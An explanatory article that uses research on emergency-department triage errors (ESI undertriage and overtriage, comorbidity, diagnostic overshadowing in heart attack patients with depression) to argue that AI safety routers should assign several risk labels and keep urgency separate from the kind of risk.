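# Routing conversations that carry several risks at once: what clinical triage errors teach about AI safeguards

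## What triage and safety routing have in common

An AI chat service handles far more conversations than its staff could read, so it uses software called a safety router to pick out the ones that need extra protection. The router may then apply a safeguard, such as passing the conversation to a more careful model, showing a crisis notice, calling in a human reviewer or alerting another person.

Suppose a user writes that they have been thinking about ending their life, and that since the afternoon their chest has felt tight and they cannot get their breath. The suicidal thoughts call for a crisis line and someone to talk to, and the physical symptoms call for a medical assessment within minutes. Single-label routing assigns each conversation exactly one kind of risk and the safeguard attached to it. If it labels this message "self-harm", the user gets a crisis notice that doesn't mention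 their chest, and if it chooses "medical emergency", they get advice to call an ambulance that doesn't address the suicidal thoughts. Label-set routing lets a conversation have no risk labels, one or several.

Hospital emergency departments also see people like this user. They have sorted patients under time pressure for decades and have measured how often they get it wrong.

### How a nurse assigns a level

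Triage means sorting people by how urgently they need care, before anyone has fully assessed them. A nurse usually does this, without trying to diagnose the patient. The Australian Department of Health and Aged Care's *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024) describes the job as making rapid decisions, often with limited information, about patients who generally have no known diagnosis. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Australasian Triage Scale in Emergency Departments* (2023) give two to five minutes as the usual time.

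In the United States, 94% of emergency departments triage patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The index has five levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse works through four decision points in a fixed order, but stops after one or two for the sickest patients.

Decision point A is whether the patient needs a life-saving intervention right now, such as help with breathing, a defibrillator or a blood transfusion. If so, the patient is level 1. Diagnostic tests do not count, even when urgent, so needing a brain scan does not by itself make a patient level 1.

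Decision point B identifies patients who could easily get worse. A patient goes to level 2 if they are in a high-risk situation, are newly confused or lethargic, or have severe pain or distress, including psychological distress. The handbook's examples include chest pain that may be a heart attack, signs of a stroke, fever in someone on chemotherapy, an actively suicidal patient, and a health worker with a fresh needle-stick injury.

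At decision point C, the nurse can presume that the remaining patients are stable, and the assessment shifts from danger to workload. The nurse estimates how many different types of resource the department will need before it can discharge, admit or transfer the patient. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5. Two blood tests count as one resource because they are the same type, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. A healthy three-year-old with earache, who needs only an examination and a prescription, is level 5.

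Decision point D is a check on the result. For an adult, a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to consider moving the patient up. The move isn't automatic. One of the handbook's practice patients has a heart rate of 102 and stays at level 3 because her other signs are normal. Another, a 72-year-old woman with chronic lung disease and an infected cat bite, has a fast pulse and fast breathing. She belongs at level 2, even though her lung disease could seem to explain both signs, because the bite may be causing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and her steroids may be blunting the usual signs of it.

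### The same steps in software

Much of this carries over to a safety router. The input is the text of a message or a conversation. From it the software produces a score, meaning an estimate of how likely danger is, or a label, or both. The escalation threshold is the probability of danger above which the service triggers a safeguard. (Where the software returns only a label, there is still a threshold somewhere, but it sits inside the model and nobody may have chosen it deliberately.)

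A fairly simple example is gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that OpenAI released for developers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that the model takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a decision with its reasoning. The developer decides what happens next. OpenAI's own ChatGPT can switch models as a safeguard. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that OpenAI would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model.

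The similarity ends at decision point D, where a nurse can take the patient's pulse. The handbook describes an alert elderly patient who complains only of dizziness but has a heart rate of 32, which makes the case level 1 no matter how well the patient looks. A router has only what the user typed, and a user who feels well enough to type may well leave out the symptom that matters.

### How urgent, and what kind of danger?

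Urgency is how soon someone must act, ranked from low to high. Kinds of risk include self-harm, medical emergencies and harm to others. It is easy to confuse urgency with the kind of risk when a single label covers both.

An ESI level indicates only how urgently a patient needs care. An actively suicidal patient and a patient with a suspected heart attack are both level 2. From the level alone, the nurse in charge of beds knows that each needs a bed quickly, but not whether the patient needs a heart monitor or someone to sit with them. Staff have to get that from the triage notes. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine wants every triage record to include, separately from the category, the "chief presenting problem(s)", a wording that allows for more than one.

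At a triage desk, the user from the opening example would probably get level 2 for the chest symptoms, level 2 for the suicidal thoughts, and level 2 for both together. Having two problems would not move the patient back in the queue, because urgencies are ordered. If the two risks have urgencies u₁ and u₂, the department can act on max(u₁, u₂), and the higher one covers the lower. On the Australasian scale, for example, a doctor who sees a category 2 patient within 10 minutes has also met the 30-minute limit for category 3. Under the College's guidelines, the most urgent feature determines the category, and staff should apply the highest appropriate category when physical and behavioural problems coexist.

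Different kinds of risk cannot be ranked on a single scale, so a system cannot combine them by taking the highest. A crisis line and an ambulance, for example, provide different help, and neither can replace the other. When a conversation carries two kinds of risk, the result has to include both, because a rule that returns only one discards the other.

Taking the higher urgency can also go wrong, though less often, because two risks may be worse together than either looks alone. In the example, the tight chest might be the result of something the person has already done. That would make it a single emergency, more urgent than separate scores for each part would suggest. The College's wording allows for this, since it bases the category on "the combined presentation".

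Nurses using the Manchester Triage System, which is common in Europe, judge the kind of problem first and its urgency second. As *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* describes it, the nurse picks one of 52 charts by main complaint ("Headache", "Shortness of breath") and then works down a list of signs, such as severe pain or a compromised airway, until one fits. That sign determines the urgency, and it does so in the same way on every chart, so a nurse who picks the wrong chart can still reach the right level. In *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System*, 361 nurses rated clinical cases, and choosing the correct sign accounted for much more of the variation in correct urgency (R² = 0.77) than choosing the correct chart did (R² = 0.16). These were test cases, not live patients, and a correct level does not guarantee correct treatment. But the results are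 decent evidence that a mistake about kind need not become a mistake about urgency if the system keeps the two judgments separate.

In AI services, the kind of risk tends to decide which safeguard applies. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI sends threats of serious harm to others to human reviewers, and in extreme cases may refer them to the police. ChatGPT users can also name a trusted contact for the service to alert, and the sample alert on OpenAI's help page mentions that the user discussed suicide. A friend who received only that alert about the user in the example would have no reason to ask about chest pain.

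The word "triage" can mislead here. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares its router to medical triage that directs patients to specialised departments, which is sorting by kind. Hospitals also sort patients this way, but an ESI level does not record the kind of problem. A router that sorts by kind could correctly name every danger in a message without indicating which one needs an immediate response.

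### Counting the errors

Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than the case turns out to be, and overtriage means rating a patient as more urgent. The Department of Health and Aged Care points out that undertriage endangers the patient, while overtriage endangers the others in the waiting room. An AI service can make similar errors. Under-escalation gives a conversation too little protection, and over-escalation gives it more than it needs.

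Take 1,000 invented cases, 100 of them truly urgent, and a system that either flags a case or leaves it alone.

| | Flagged | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not urgent | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone, here 720 of 900, also 80%. The base rate is the share of true cases among everything the system sees, here 10%. That is roughly realistic for a hospital emergency department, where Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, put critically ill patients at around 10%. The ESI has five levels, and errors can occur between any of them, so studies commonly treat levels 1 and 2 as "flagged" and levels 3 to 5 as "left alone".

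It helps to check what any published error rate is a share of. The 20 missed patients are 2% of all cases but 20% of the urgent ones, and papers report undertriage both ways.

The base rate matters more than people tend to expect. The chance that a flagged case is a true one is

(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

In the table this comes to 80 of 260, or 31%. If the base rate falls to 1 in 100 while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the figure drops to about 4%. At 1 in 1,000 it is 0.4%, or one correct flag in 250. Even a specificity of 99.9% would leave more than half the flags wrong at that base rate. Chat services probably have base rates closer to this low end than hospitals do. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) contrasts hundreds of millions of safe interactions every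 day with the "much rarer cases" that need added caution.

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. In *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit*, researchers tested a Swedish model for sorting injured patients on Norwegian records. The model gave 5.0% undertriage and 61.0% overtriage at one setting, and 16.8% and 35.0% at another. A better model can give less overtriage for the same undertriage, but somebody still has to choose the setting based on how bad each error is.

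Co-occurring risks, meaning two or more kinds of risk in the same person or conversation, complicate the table. If the router labels the opening message "self-harm", the result is a success in a table of dangerous conversations (the top left cell) but a miss in a table of medical emergencies. An evaluation that counts only whether the router caught any risk will therefore overstate how well it protects people with two problems. Using a separate table for each kind of risk fixes this, but it requires test cases labelled with every risk present, not just the most obvious one.

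### Finding out about mistakes

All of these numbers depend on knowing which cases were truly urgent, which hospitals can check afterwards. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) defined triage errors by the care that patients went on to receive. If a nurse chose level 3 and the patient then needed a life-saving intervention, the case counted as undertriage. If a nurse chose level 2 and the patient used fewer than two types of resource, it counted as overtriage. Other studies use more clear-cut outcomes. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) checked triage levels from 418,025 emergency stays at one American centre against death in hospital or admission to intensive care within 24 hours. Among patients aged 80 and over, the observed risk was 1.96 times that of adults under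 65 at the same levels, a difference nurses could not have seen from the triage desk.

The check is imperfect because, as Wandl and colleagues note, there is no generally accepted standard for who was truly urgent, so early death and intensive care are used as proxies. Both are physical outcomes, so they fit psychiatric patients poorly. Sax and colleagues acknowledge that distress and psychosocial complexity are hard to capture from records, and they could not count specialist consultations as a resource because these were recorded inconsistently. Under their definition, a suicidal patient at level 2 who needed one set of blood tests and a long talk with a psychiatrist would look overtriaged, even though the nurse had followed the handbook.

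A chat service is much worse off, because it has no later record for most users. It seldom learns whether they slept it off, called a friend or died. It can, however, test the system on conversations written for the purpose. OpenAI reports that in long conversations designed to emulate high-risk situations, its 2026 updates improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Those tests measure how often the model gave the response its designers intended, not whether that response was enough for a real person. They also covered only self-harm and harm to others, not a medical emergency in the same conversation. Human review helps somewhat, since trained staff check each trusted-contact alert before it goes out. But the reviewers are also judging from the conversation, and OpenAI warns that even a reviewed alert "may not always reflect exactly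 what someone is experiencing". Reviewing alerts also doesn't find the conversations that never triggered one.

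## The Emergency Severity Index: five million adult visits and children in behavioural crisis

Kaiser Permanente Northern California both insures and treats its members, so its records often cover what happened to a patient before and after a visit to the emergency department. Sax and colleagues used those records to check the triage levels assigned at 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 departments between 2016 and 2020. They believe this is the largest check of the index so far.

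Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses first agreed on which interventions count as critical and sorted them into four grades. The top grade covers death in the department and life-saving treatment within an hour of arrival, such as putting the patient on a ventilator, transfusing blood or moving them straight to intensive care. The second grade covers the same events later in the visit. It also includes a further list of emergency drugs and injections of psychiatric drugs. Pairs of clinicians then reviewed 200 visits without seeing the computed result, and agreed with it 96% of the time. The disagreements came from pain, long consultations and psychosocial problems.

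### One visit in three

By these definitions, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, rating the patient as not urgent enough in 3.3% and too urgent in 28.9%. Many of these errors probably mattered little. Sax and colleagues counted about a third of the undertriage and a quarter of the overtriage as meaningful. Overtriage was meaningful if a patient at level 2 or 3 went home without using any resources.

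The 3.3% undertriage rate is low partly because it is a share of all visits, and few visits are critical. Of the patients who needed a first- or second-grade intervention, nurses had put only 65.9% in level 1 or 2 and the rest in levels 3 to 5. Those undertriaged patients included some with septic shock at level 3 who went on to need a ventilator, and stroke patients at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs.

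Specificity was 83.4%. Together with the number of patients at each level, these figures imply that roughly 3% of visits involved an intervention that critical, and that about one in nine patients at level 1 or 2 went on to need one. The other eight were not necessarily triaged wrongly, because level 2 is for patients who might get worse, and most of them don't. The paper also lists "predictive values" of 3.3 and 0.4, which look like mislabelled likelihood ratios.

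When patients needed life-saving treatment within the hour, nurses chose level 2 in 46.8% of cases and levels 3 to 5 in 14.1%. The study counts both as undertriage, for a total of 60.9%, but the second mistake is worse, because level 2 patients should still get a bed at once, while patients given levels 3 to 5, in about 4,000 visits, joined the ordinary queue.

The index did better in earlier studies. Wandl and colleagues pooled 27 of them, covering 510,777 patients, and estimated a sensitivity of about 82%, both for patients who died soon after triage and for those who went to intensive care. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of outcome, since Sax and colleagues also counted drugs and procedures that patients can receive without being close to death. Sensitivity for mortality ranged from 46% to 100% across the individual studies, so any single figure for triage accuracy should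 be reported with the outcome and patients it is based on.

### Patients who were already ill

Sax and colleagues also used the records to study patients with several illnesses. Kaiser gives its members a comorbidity score based on their diagnoses over the past 12 months. The table gives relative risks, each measured against correct triage and adjusted for age, vital signs, hospital and other features of the visit. The comorbidity rows use patients with a low score as the comparison group, and the other rows use patients without the feature. A value of 1.00 means no difference.

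| | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|
| High comorbidity score | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| Moderate comorbidity score | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Insulin or sulfonylurea use | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Intensive care in past 30 days | 1.30 or 1.37 | 0.96 |
| Any hospital stay in past 30 days | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| Emergency visit in past 30 days | 0.86 | 1.04 |
| Chemotherapy | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Immunosuppressant use | 0.99 | 0.90 |

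(The paper gives both figures for recent intensive care, one in a table and the other in its text.)

A high score was associated with 22% more undertriage and 17% less overtriage. But a moderate score was associated with slightly less undertriage than a low one, so the risk of undertriage does not rise steadily with the number of illnesses. Recent intensive care was also associated with more undertriage, but a recent hospital stay in general was not.

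In the unadjusted counts, nurses chose the correct level in 82% of visits by patients with high scores, who had the most illness, and in 65% of visits by patients with low scores. Nearly all of that difference is overtriage, which was 14% in the high-score group and 32% in the low-score group.

Part of the pattern follows from how overtriage and undertriage are defined. A patient with heart failure and kidney disease usually has at least two types of test, and so will rarely count as overtriaged at level 2 or 3, whatever the nurse's reasoning. The same patient is more likely to need a critical intervention, and so has more chances to be undertriaged.

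Low blood sugar explains a good part of the insulin figure. Concentrated dextrose, which treats it, counts as a second-grade drug and accounted for 11,984 of the undertriaged visits. More than half of those patients were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, a diabetes drug that can also lower blood sugar too far. Their visits make up roughly a quarter of undertriaged visits by patients on these drugs. Some of these patients may have been triaged wrongly, but others may have had a normal reading on arrival and a low one three hours later.

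Chemotherapy shows the opposite pattern, which is surprising for such a vulnerable group. One possible reason is that nurses are taught to recognise fever in a patient on chemotherapy as a textbook example of level 2. If that is right, a rule about a specific pair of problems may protect patients better than general advice to be careful with complicated cases. The study was not designed to test this, though.

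These figures don't show that a second illness caused staff to assign the wrong level. Patients with many illnesses may be more likely to deteriorate after triage, and the measure can't fully separate that from a bad first judgement. The figures also can't isolate diagnostic overshadowing, in which staff attribute a new symptom to a condition they already know about. The comorbidity score covers a year of diagnoses, so it doesn't indicate whether a patient had two urgent problems at triage, the situation that matters most for routing.

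Results for older patients depend heavily on the measure used. Sax and colleagues found the lowest adjusted risk of undertriage at ages 80 and over, at 0.66 times that of patients aged 18 to 29. Nguyen found that this age group had nearly twice the risk at the same triage levels, and that the index ranked older patients less well. Its C statistic, roughly the chance that a patient who died or went to intensive care had a more urgent level than one who did not, was 0.754 at 80 and over and 0.818 at 18 to 64. Both findings can be true because Sax and colleagues adjusted for vital signs and illness, which removes much of the added risk of old age, and counted many drugs and procedures as well as intensive care and death in the department.

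Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage. For Black men compared with White women, the figures were 41.0% and 9.9%. Because both errors were more common for Black patients, moving the threshold for everyone would not fix the problem. Hispanic patients had about the same adjusted risk of undertriage as White patients. Undertriage also varied threefold between the best and worst hospitals.

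### The cost in minutes

A wrong level matters mainly if it changes the care that follows. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) studied nearly the same visits in *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*. They found that undertriaged high-acuity patients waited 8 minutes longer for care than those whose high acuity the nurse had recognised. Overtriaged low-acuity patients waited 3 minutes longer than other low-acuity patients, and their visits lasted 42 minutes longer. As in the first study, the undertriaged group had more comorbidity, more high-risk medication and more recent health care. Kaiser Permanente's *Current emergency room methods often overtriage children*, which also summarises the adult results, reports no increase in mortality with undertriage or the delay.

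These effects are smaller than the error rates might suggest. A likely reason is that doctors and nurses see the patient again after triage. Wandl and colleagues stress that later staff must be careful even with patients triaged as low urgency, because triage alone would overlook about one high-risk patient in five. Undertriaged patients may also have looked less ill on arrival because they were less ill, in ways that the adjustments missed, which would hide some of the harm.

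An average over millions of visits can hide larger delays in particular diseases. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) studied 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous diagnoses: bleeding around the brain, a tear in the wall of the aorta, or a major heart attack that shows clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG). Nurses had undertriaged 36.7% of them.

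For bleeding around the brain, undertriage added only 2.4 minutes to the wait for a scan order but 33.3 minutes to the wait for a blood pressure drug order. The evidence for giving those drugs early is limited, so the longer delay may matter less than it appears to. Undertriaged patients with a torn aorta waited 8.9 minutes longer for a scan order and 17.6 minutes longer for a drug order, and they left for definitive care 64 minutes later. That extra hour matters because earlier studies put the death rate for one form of this condition at 0.5% to 2% for every hour after symptoms begin.

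Nurses wrongly put 16.1% of heart attack patients at level 3, but the wait for an ECG order differed by less than a minute between these patients and the other heart attack patients. All 21 departments had a protocol that let the triage nurse get an ECG quickly when a heart attack was possible, and the typical order came within 5 minutes of arrival. Ambulance crews had also diagnosed some of the patients on the way in. Nearly four in five heart attack patients had chest pain as a main complaint, compared with fewer than half of the patients with a torn aorta.

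This seems to be the most useful result in the series for anyone designing a safety router. The hospital tied one safeguard to the type of complaint, and it worked regardless of urgency level, so a patient at level 3 could still get the ECG. A router that allowed only one outcome per conversation couldn't assign both an urgency level and a separate safeguard.

### Version 5 of the index

All the adult figures above come from version 4, and Sax and colleagues warn against applying them to version 5, which the Emergency Nurses Association published in 2023. The association calls the algorithm "fundamentally unchanged", but it dropped two questions from decision point B because nurses had been letting the number of free beds influence the level they assigned. It also put more weight on abnormal vital signs and replaced some practice cases that had reinforced bias, particularly those about sepsis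 and anxiety.

These changes are sensible, but there is still little evidence that they reduced errors. The handbook cites an accuracy of 59% in assigning levels and about 43% at decision point B, but both figures come from studies that predate version 5. The closest thing to a large test is a study that applied version 5 criteria to children's visits from 2021 to 2023, most of which would have taken place before departments could have adopted that version.

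### Children in behavioural crisis

Children are generally harder to triage than adults. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024), also from the Kaiser group, analysed 1,016,816 visits by children and found that only 34.1% were triaged correctly, while 58.5% were overtriaged and 7.4% undertriaged. Comorbid illness was again associated with more undertriage, with relative risks of 1.11 to 1.2 according to MDedge. MDedge also mentions an editorial's objection that the study left common procedures out of its outcome measure, which may have inflated the overtriage figure.

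Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, studied only children who came in with a mental or behavioural complaint. They analysed 78,411 visits to 15 American emergency departments, mostly at children's hospitals, by patients aged 5 to 17. The main diagnosis was a depressive disorder in about a quarter of the visits and suicide or self-injury in nearly another quarter.

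Nurses put 83.5% of these visits at level 2. Among the 74,564 visits with complete vital signs, Hoffmann and colleagues classified 57.1% as overtriaged, 8.5% as undertriaged and 34.4% as correct. For children aged 5 to 9, the overtriage rate was 81.2%.

The overtriage figure is almost certainly too high. A level 2 rating counted as correct only with abnormal vital signs, severe pain, reduced consciousness or an emergency drug. The registry did not record whether a child was a danger to anyone, so a suicidal child whom the nurse had rightly put at level 2 could count as overtriaged. The adult study had the same problem. The hospitals admitted, observed or transferred about 56% of the children at levels 1 and 2, which would be unlikely if most of them had been rated too urgent.

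The concentration at level 2 does not depend on that definition, and it is a problem even if all those decisions were correct. Levels help staff decide who goes first only if patients get different ones. With the distribution in this study, two children picked at random would have the same level 71% of the time, compared with 45% for two adults in the Kaiser data. If ten of these children are waiting, about eight are probably at level 2, and staff have to choose between them on other grounds. *Reliability and Validity of the Australian Mental Health Triage Scale* calls this clustering "compression" of the scores. Hoffmann and colleagues worry that it leaves the choice to subjective judgement, which is open to bias.

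The design of the index makes compression likely. Nurses are told to put patients who are a danger to themselves or others at level 2, but the index offers little other guidance on behavioural complaints. Its list of resources includes blood tests, scans and specialist consultations, but not one-to-one observation or physical restraint. A child who needs an adult in the room all night takes up a member of staff, but this work doesn't add to the child's resource count.

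Some evidence suggests that the triage level no longer affects the order in which doctors see these children. Foster, Ormseth and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Triage Score and Resource Use for Children*, used a national survey of American emergency visits from 2017 to 2021. Among children without a behavioural complaint, the wait for a clinician was 19% shorter at levels 1 and 2 than at levels 4 and 5. Among children with a behavioural complaint, the adjusted wait was practically the same (a ratio of 0.99). That estimate comes from only 504 sampled visits, and its margin of error runs from a 32% shorter wait to a 46% longer one, so a real effect is still possible. Low-urgency behavioural cases were not reliably simple either. At levels 4 and 5, 32.1% of behavioural visits used more than one type of resource, about twice the share among other children.

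A chat service could have the same problem. If its router sends every conversation that mentions suicide to one queue for human review, reviewers won't know which conversation to open first, even if every label is correct.

In Foster and colleagues' study, the child also had a medical reason for coming in 62% of the behavioural visits. This is only a rough measure of how common co-occurring problems are, because any non-behavioural reason counted and many were presumably minor. Even so, a system designed for one kind of problem per child would be wrong about most of this group. In Hoffmann and colleagues' sample, 13% of the children who came in with a behavioural complaint left with a main diagnosis that was not a mental health condition. Some of them had probably taken overdoses, which are also medical emergencies but which the study counted as behavioural complaints from age 10.

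Compared with White children, Hispanic children had 1.46 times the adjusted odds of undertriage and Black children had 1.28 times the odds. Children whose families preferred Spanish had 1.31 times the odds of those whose families preferred English. Black children also had higher odds of overtriage (1.17 times as high), as did Black adults in the Kaiser data.

Raw undertriage rates barely differ by race, at 8.1% for Hispanic children, 8.3% for Black children and 8.5% for White children. The racial gap appears only after adjustment for the hospital, the child's age, the time of arrival and other features of the visit. This can happen if, for instance, Hispanic children tended to go to hospitals with little undertriage but were undertriaged more often than White children at the same hospital. The language gap appears even without adjustment, with rates of 10.4% for Spanish and 8.3% for English.

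Hoffmann and colleagues suggest implicit bias and too little use of professional interpreters as causes. They also note that the standard used to judge triage may be biased, because it depends on the care each child received. If a department orders fewer tests for one group than it should, some children in that group will be counted as overtriaged when the nurse was right, and some undertriage will be missed. The adult figures may be biased in the same way.

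Hoffmann and colleagues discuss an alternative for behavioural complaints, the Australian Mental Health Triage Scale, which describes observed behaviour and reported symptoms for each of five categories. They cite a comparison on 100 adults in which an Australian scale rated fewer patients as urgent than the ESI did and spread patients over more levels. A wider spread is an improvement only if the patients rated most urgent really are the most urgent. One American children's emergency department that adopted the scale had fewer staff injuries and shorter visits afterwards, but it had changed its staffing and rooms at the same time.

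## Heart attack patients with depression on their charts

A comorbidity score combines a patient's illnesses into one number, so it can't show whether a particular diagnosis on the chart changes how staff see a different problem. Researchers in Ontario looked for that effect with depression as the charted diagnosis and heart attack as the emergency.

The researchers studied 6,784 patients admitted to 96 hospitals with a heart attack between April 2004 and March 2005. Blood tests plus symptoms or ECG changes had confirmed every diagnosis. The standard for correct triage is unusually clear because Canada's five-level scale puts anyone with a suspected heart attack at level 1 or 2. Nurses who assigned a less urgent level were not always careless, since about a third of heart attack patients have no chest pain. The researchers left out patients who had an ECG or clot-dissolving drugs in the ambulance,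 which would largely have decided their triage level before a nurse saw them.

A history of depression appeared on the charts of 680 patients (10%). Nurses gave 39.1% of these patients a low priority (levels 3 to 5), compared with 32.7% of the others. After adjustment for other patient characteristics, the odds of a low priority were 1.26 times as high for patients with depression on their charts.

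The raw gap of 6.4 percentage points amounts to about 44 of the 680 patients. Nurses also gave a low priority to about one in three patients with no depression on their charts. Depression therefore accounts for only a small part of the undertriage in these hospitals.

### The comparison with asthma and lung disease

The researchers checked whether other long-term illnesses on a chart also made a low priority more likely, since any such illness might distract the nurse, or patients with long histories might be harder to assess. They chose two comparison diseases in advance, asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Both are common and can readily explain breathlessness, and the researchers did not regard either as a risk factor for heart attack. The odds ratio for a low priority was 0.88 with asthma and 1.12 with COPD, and neither was statistically significant. Diabetes, smoking,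 high cholesterol and high blood pressure made no clear difference either.

The researchers' conclusion that depression itself has a particular effect is a little too strong, because a significant result and a non-significant one can be too close to tell apart. Working back from the published p-values, the difference between depression and asthma is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.01), but the difference between depression and COPD easily could be (p is about 0.4).

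### Delays after triage

The researchers also measured how long patients waited for three steps in their care. "Door-to-needle" time runs from arrival to the start of a clot-dissolving drug, and "door-to-balloon" time runs from arrival until a doctor inflates a balloon inside the blocked artery to reopen it.

| | Median, depression on chart | Median, other patients | Target | Adjusted odds ratio for missing the target |
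|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door to ECG | 20 min | 17 min | under 10 min | 1.39 |
| Door to needle | 53 min | 37 min | under 30 min | 1.62 |
| Door to balloon | 251 min | 110 min | under 90 min | 9.12 |

The striking figures in the last row support a delay, but they don't give a reliable estimate of its size. So few patients had the balloon procedure that the researchers couldn't adjust for everything they wanted to. The p-value of 0.019 implies a margin of error from roughly 1.4 to 58. A quarter of the patients with depression who had the procedure waited more than 795 minutes, or over 13 hours. Waits that long probably mean that staff recognised the heart attack late or did not treat it as an emergency, and in a small group a few such patients can shift the median a lot.

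Recent English data show no such gap. *Mental disorders, receipt of cardiac care following myocardial infarction* (Fleetwood, Nolan and colleagues, 2026) compared the care of 210,120 heart attack patients between November 2019 and February 2023. When patients had the balloon procedure for the type of heart attack that shows clearly on an ECG, hospitals met the door-to-balloon targets about as often for those with a history of depression as for those without a mental disorder.

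Differences did appear in the other main type of heart attack, which is less obvious on an ECG and leaves more to doctors' judgment. Patients with depression had lower odds of being eligible for angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries (odds ratio 0.78), and eligible patients had lower odds of getting it (0.81). The second difference appears mainly after adjustment, since the unadjusted rates were 85.9% for patients with depression and 86.5% for the comparison group. The difference was large for schizophrenia, with 71.0% of eligible patients having the test (odds ratio 0.25). *Psychiatric comorbidity and disparities in the invasive management of acute myocardial infarction* similarly found, in American hospital data from 2016 to 2023, that patients with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder had lower odds of a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart (adjusted odds ratio 0.56).

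Fleetwood and colleagues suggest that slower, staged decisions leave more room for inequality. That fits the evidence from the Kaiser hospitals, where a protocol for suspected heart attacks got patients an ECG quickly even when the triage level was wrong. But the English and Ontario studies measured depression differently. The English researchers used general practice and hospital records, which showed depression in about a quarter of patients, and could not tell whether emergency staff knew about it. The Ontario researchers counted only depression that staff had noted on the emergency chart.

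The Ontario delays also remained when the researchers adjusted for triage level, although the delay in giving clot-dissolving drugs was no longer statistically significant. At Kaiser, a second look by doctors and nurses probably limited the harm from a wrong triage level. In Ontario, the staff who took a second look could read the same chart, so they may have made the same mistake as the triage nurse.

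### How a known condition hides a new one

The Ontario researchers suspect that staff attributed the patients' symptoms to depression or anxiety, an error called diagnostic overshadowing. *Diagnostic overshadowing* (Hallyburton, 2022) describes it as a likely contributor to the higher death rate among people with mental illness. The idea dates from 1982 and originally concerned people with learning disabilities, according to *Diagnostic Overshadowing Dangers* (Raven, 2017), a commentary for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality on the following case.

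A clinic sent a 72-year-old woman to an emergency department because she seemed confused when she came for her daily dose of methadone, an opioid used to treat opioid addiction. She had pain in her back and upper abdomen, low blood pressure and a heart rate of 140. Fluids raised her blood pressure but did not slow her heart. Her first blood tests showed a raised level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle.

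A scan of her abdomen revealed several spinal fractures, possibly pressing on the spinal cord. Staff called the neurosurgeons, gave her pain relief and ordered a second scan, which confirmed the pressure about 13 hours after admission. She went to an ordinary ward with a fast pulse and pain in her upper abdomen, which the team attributed to the fractures. By the next morning her troponin had risen more than fiftyfold, but the result did not reach the team until 28 hours into her stay. An ECG then showed a heart attack. An ultrasound showed her heart pumping out only about 10% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat, when more than half is normal.

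Staff knew two facts that seemed to explain her condition, her history of opioid abuse and her fracture. Raven writes that they confused the opioid history with her current, appropriate treatment and assumed she was seeking drugs, which made her pain less credible to them and made them less watchful. The fracture explained her back pain well but her abdominal pain less well. The team anchored on it, meaning they held to a first impression when later evidence should have changed it. Neither fact obviously explained the troponin.

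After diagnosing the heart attack, the doctors delayed treating the artery because they wanted the neurosurgeons to approve the anti-clotting drugs first, given the fracture. A system that detects both problems still needs a way to decide what to do when the treatment for one could make the other worse.

Some of the reasoning behind overshadowing is sound. *The Mental Health–Acute Coronary Syndrome Continuum* explains that panic attacks and heart attacks can be impossible to tell apart without an ECG and blood tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in 100 people with chest pain are having a heart attack (odds of 1 to 9). If people with depression have heart attacks as often as anyone else but get chest pain from harmless causes twice as often, their odds are 1 to 18, or about 5%, so a nurse would be right to think a heart attack less likely in such a patient. But a 5% chance still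 justifies an immediate ECG, so the triage level should not change. And if depression also raises the risk of heart disease, as some studies suggest, the probability falls by less.

The Ontario data include nobody whose chest pain turned out to be harmless, so they can't show how well nurses judged these odds. Sensitivity was 60.9% with depression on the chart and 67.3% without it, but specificity can't be calculated from these data.

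### Psychiatric patients often get higher priority

A 2012 study by two of the same researchers and other colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. It covered 51,381 patients with mood or psychotic disorders at 155 Ontario emergency departments between 2007 and 2009. Nurses gave these patients a somewhat higher priority than other patients, and did not downgrade them when the department was busy. After adjustment, psychiatric patients waited 10 minutes longer than others for a doctor in quiet periods, but 48 minutes less under severe crowding. But the most urgent psychiatric patients waited about 30 minutes longer than other high-priority patients.

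The two findings are compatible because the patients were different. The 2012 study included only patients whose main complaint and main diagnosis were both psychiatric. Mental illness was the reason for their visit, and the Canadian guidelines specify triage levels for it. The heart attack patients had depression on their charts but needed emergency care for something else.

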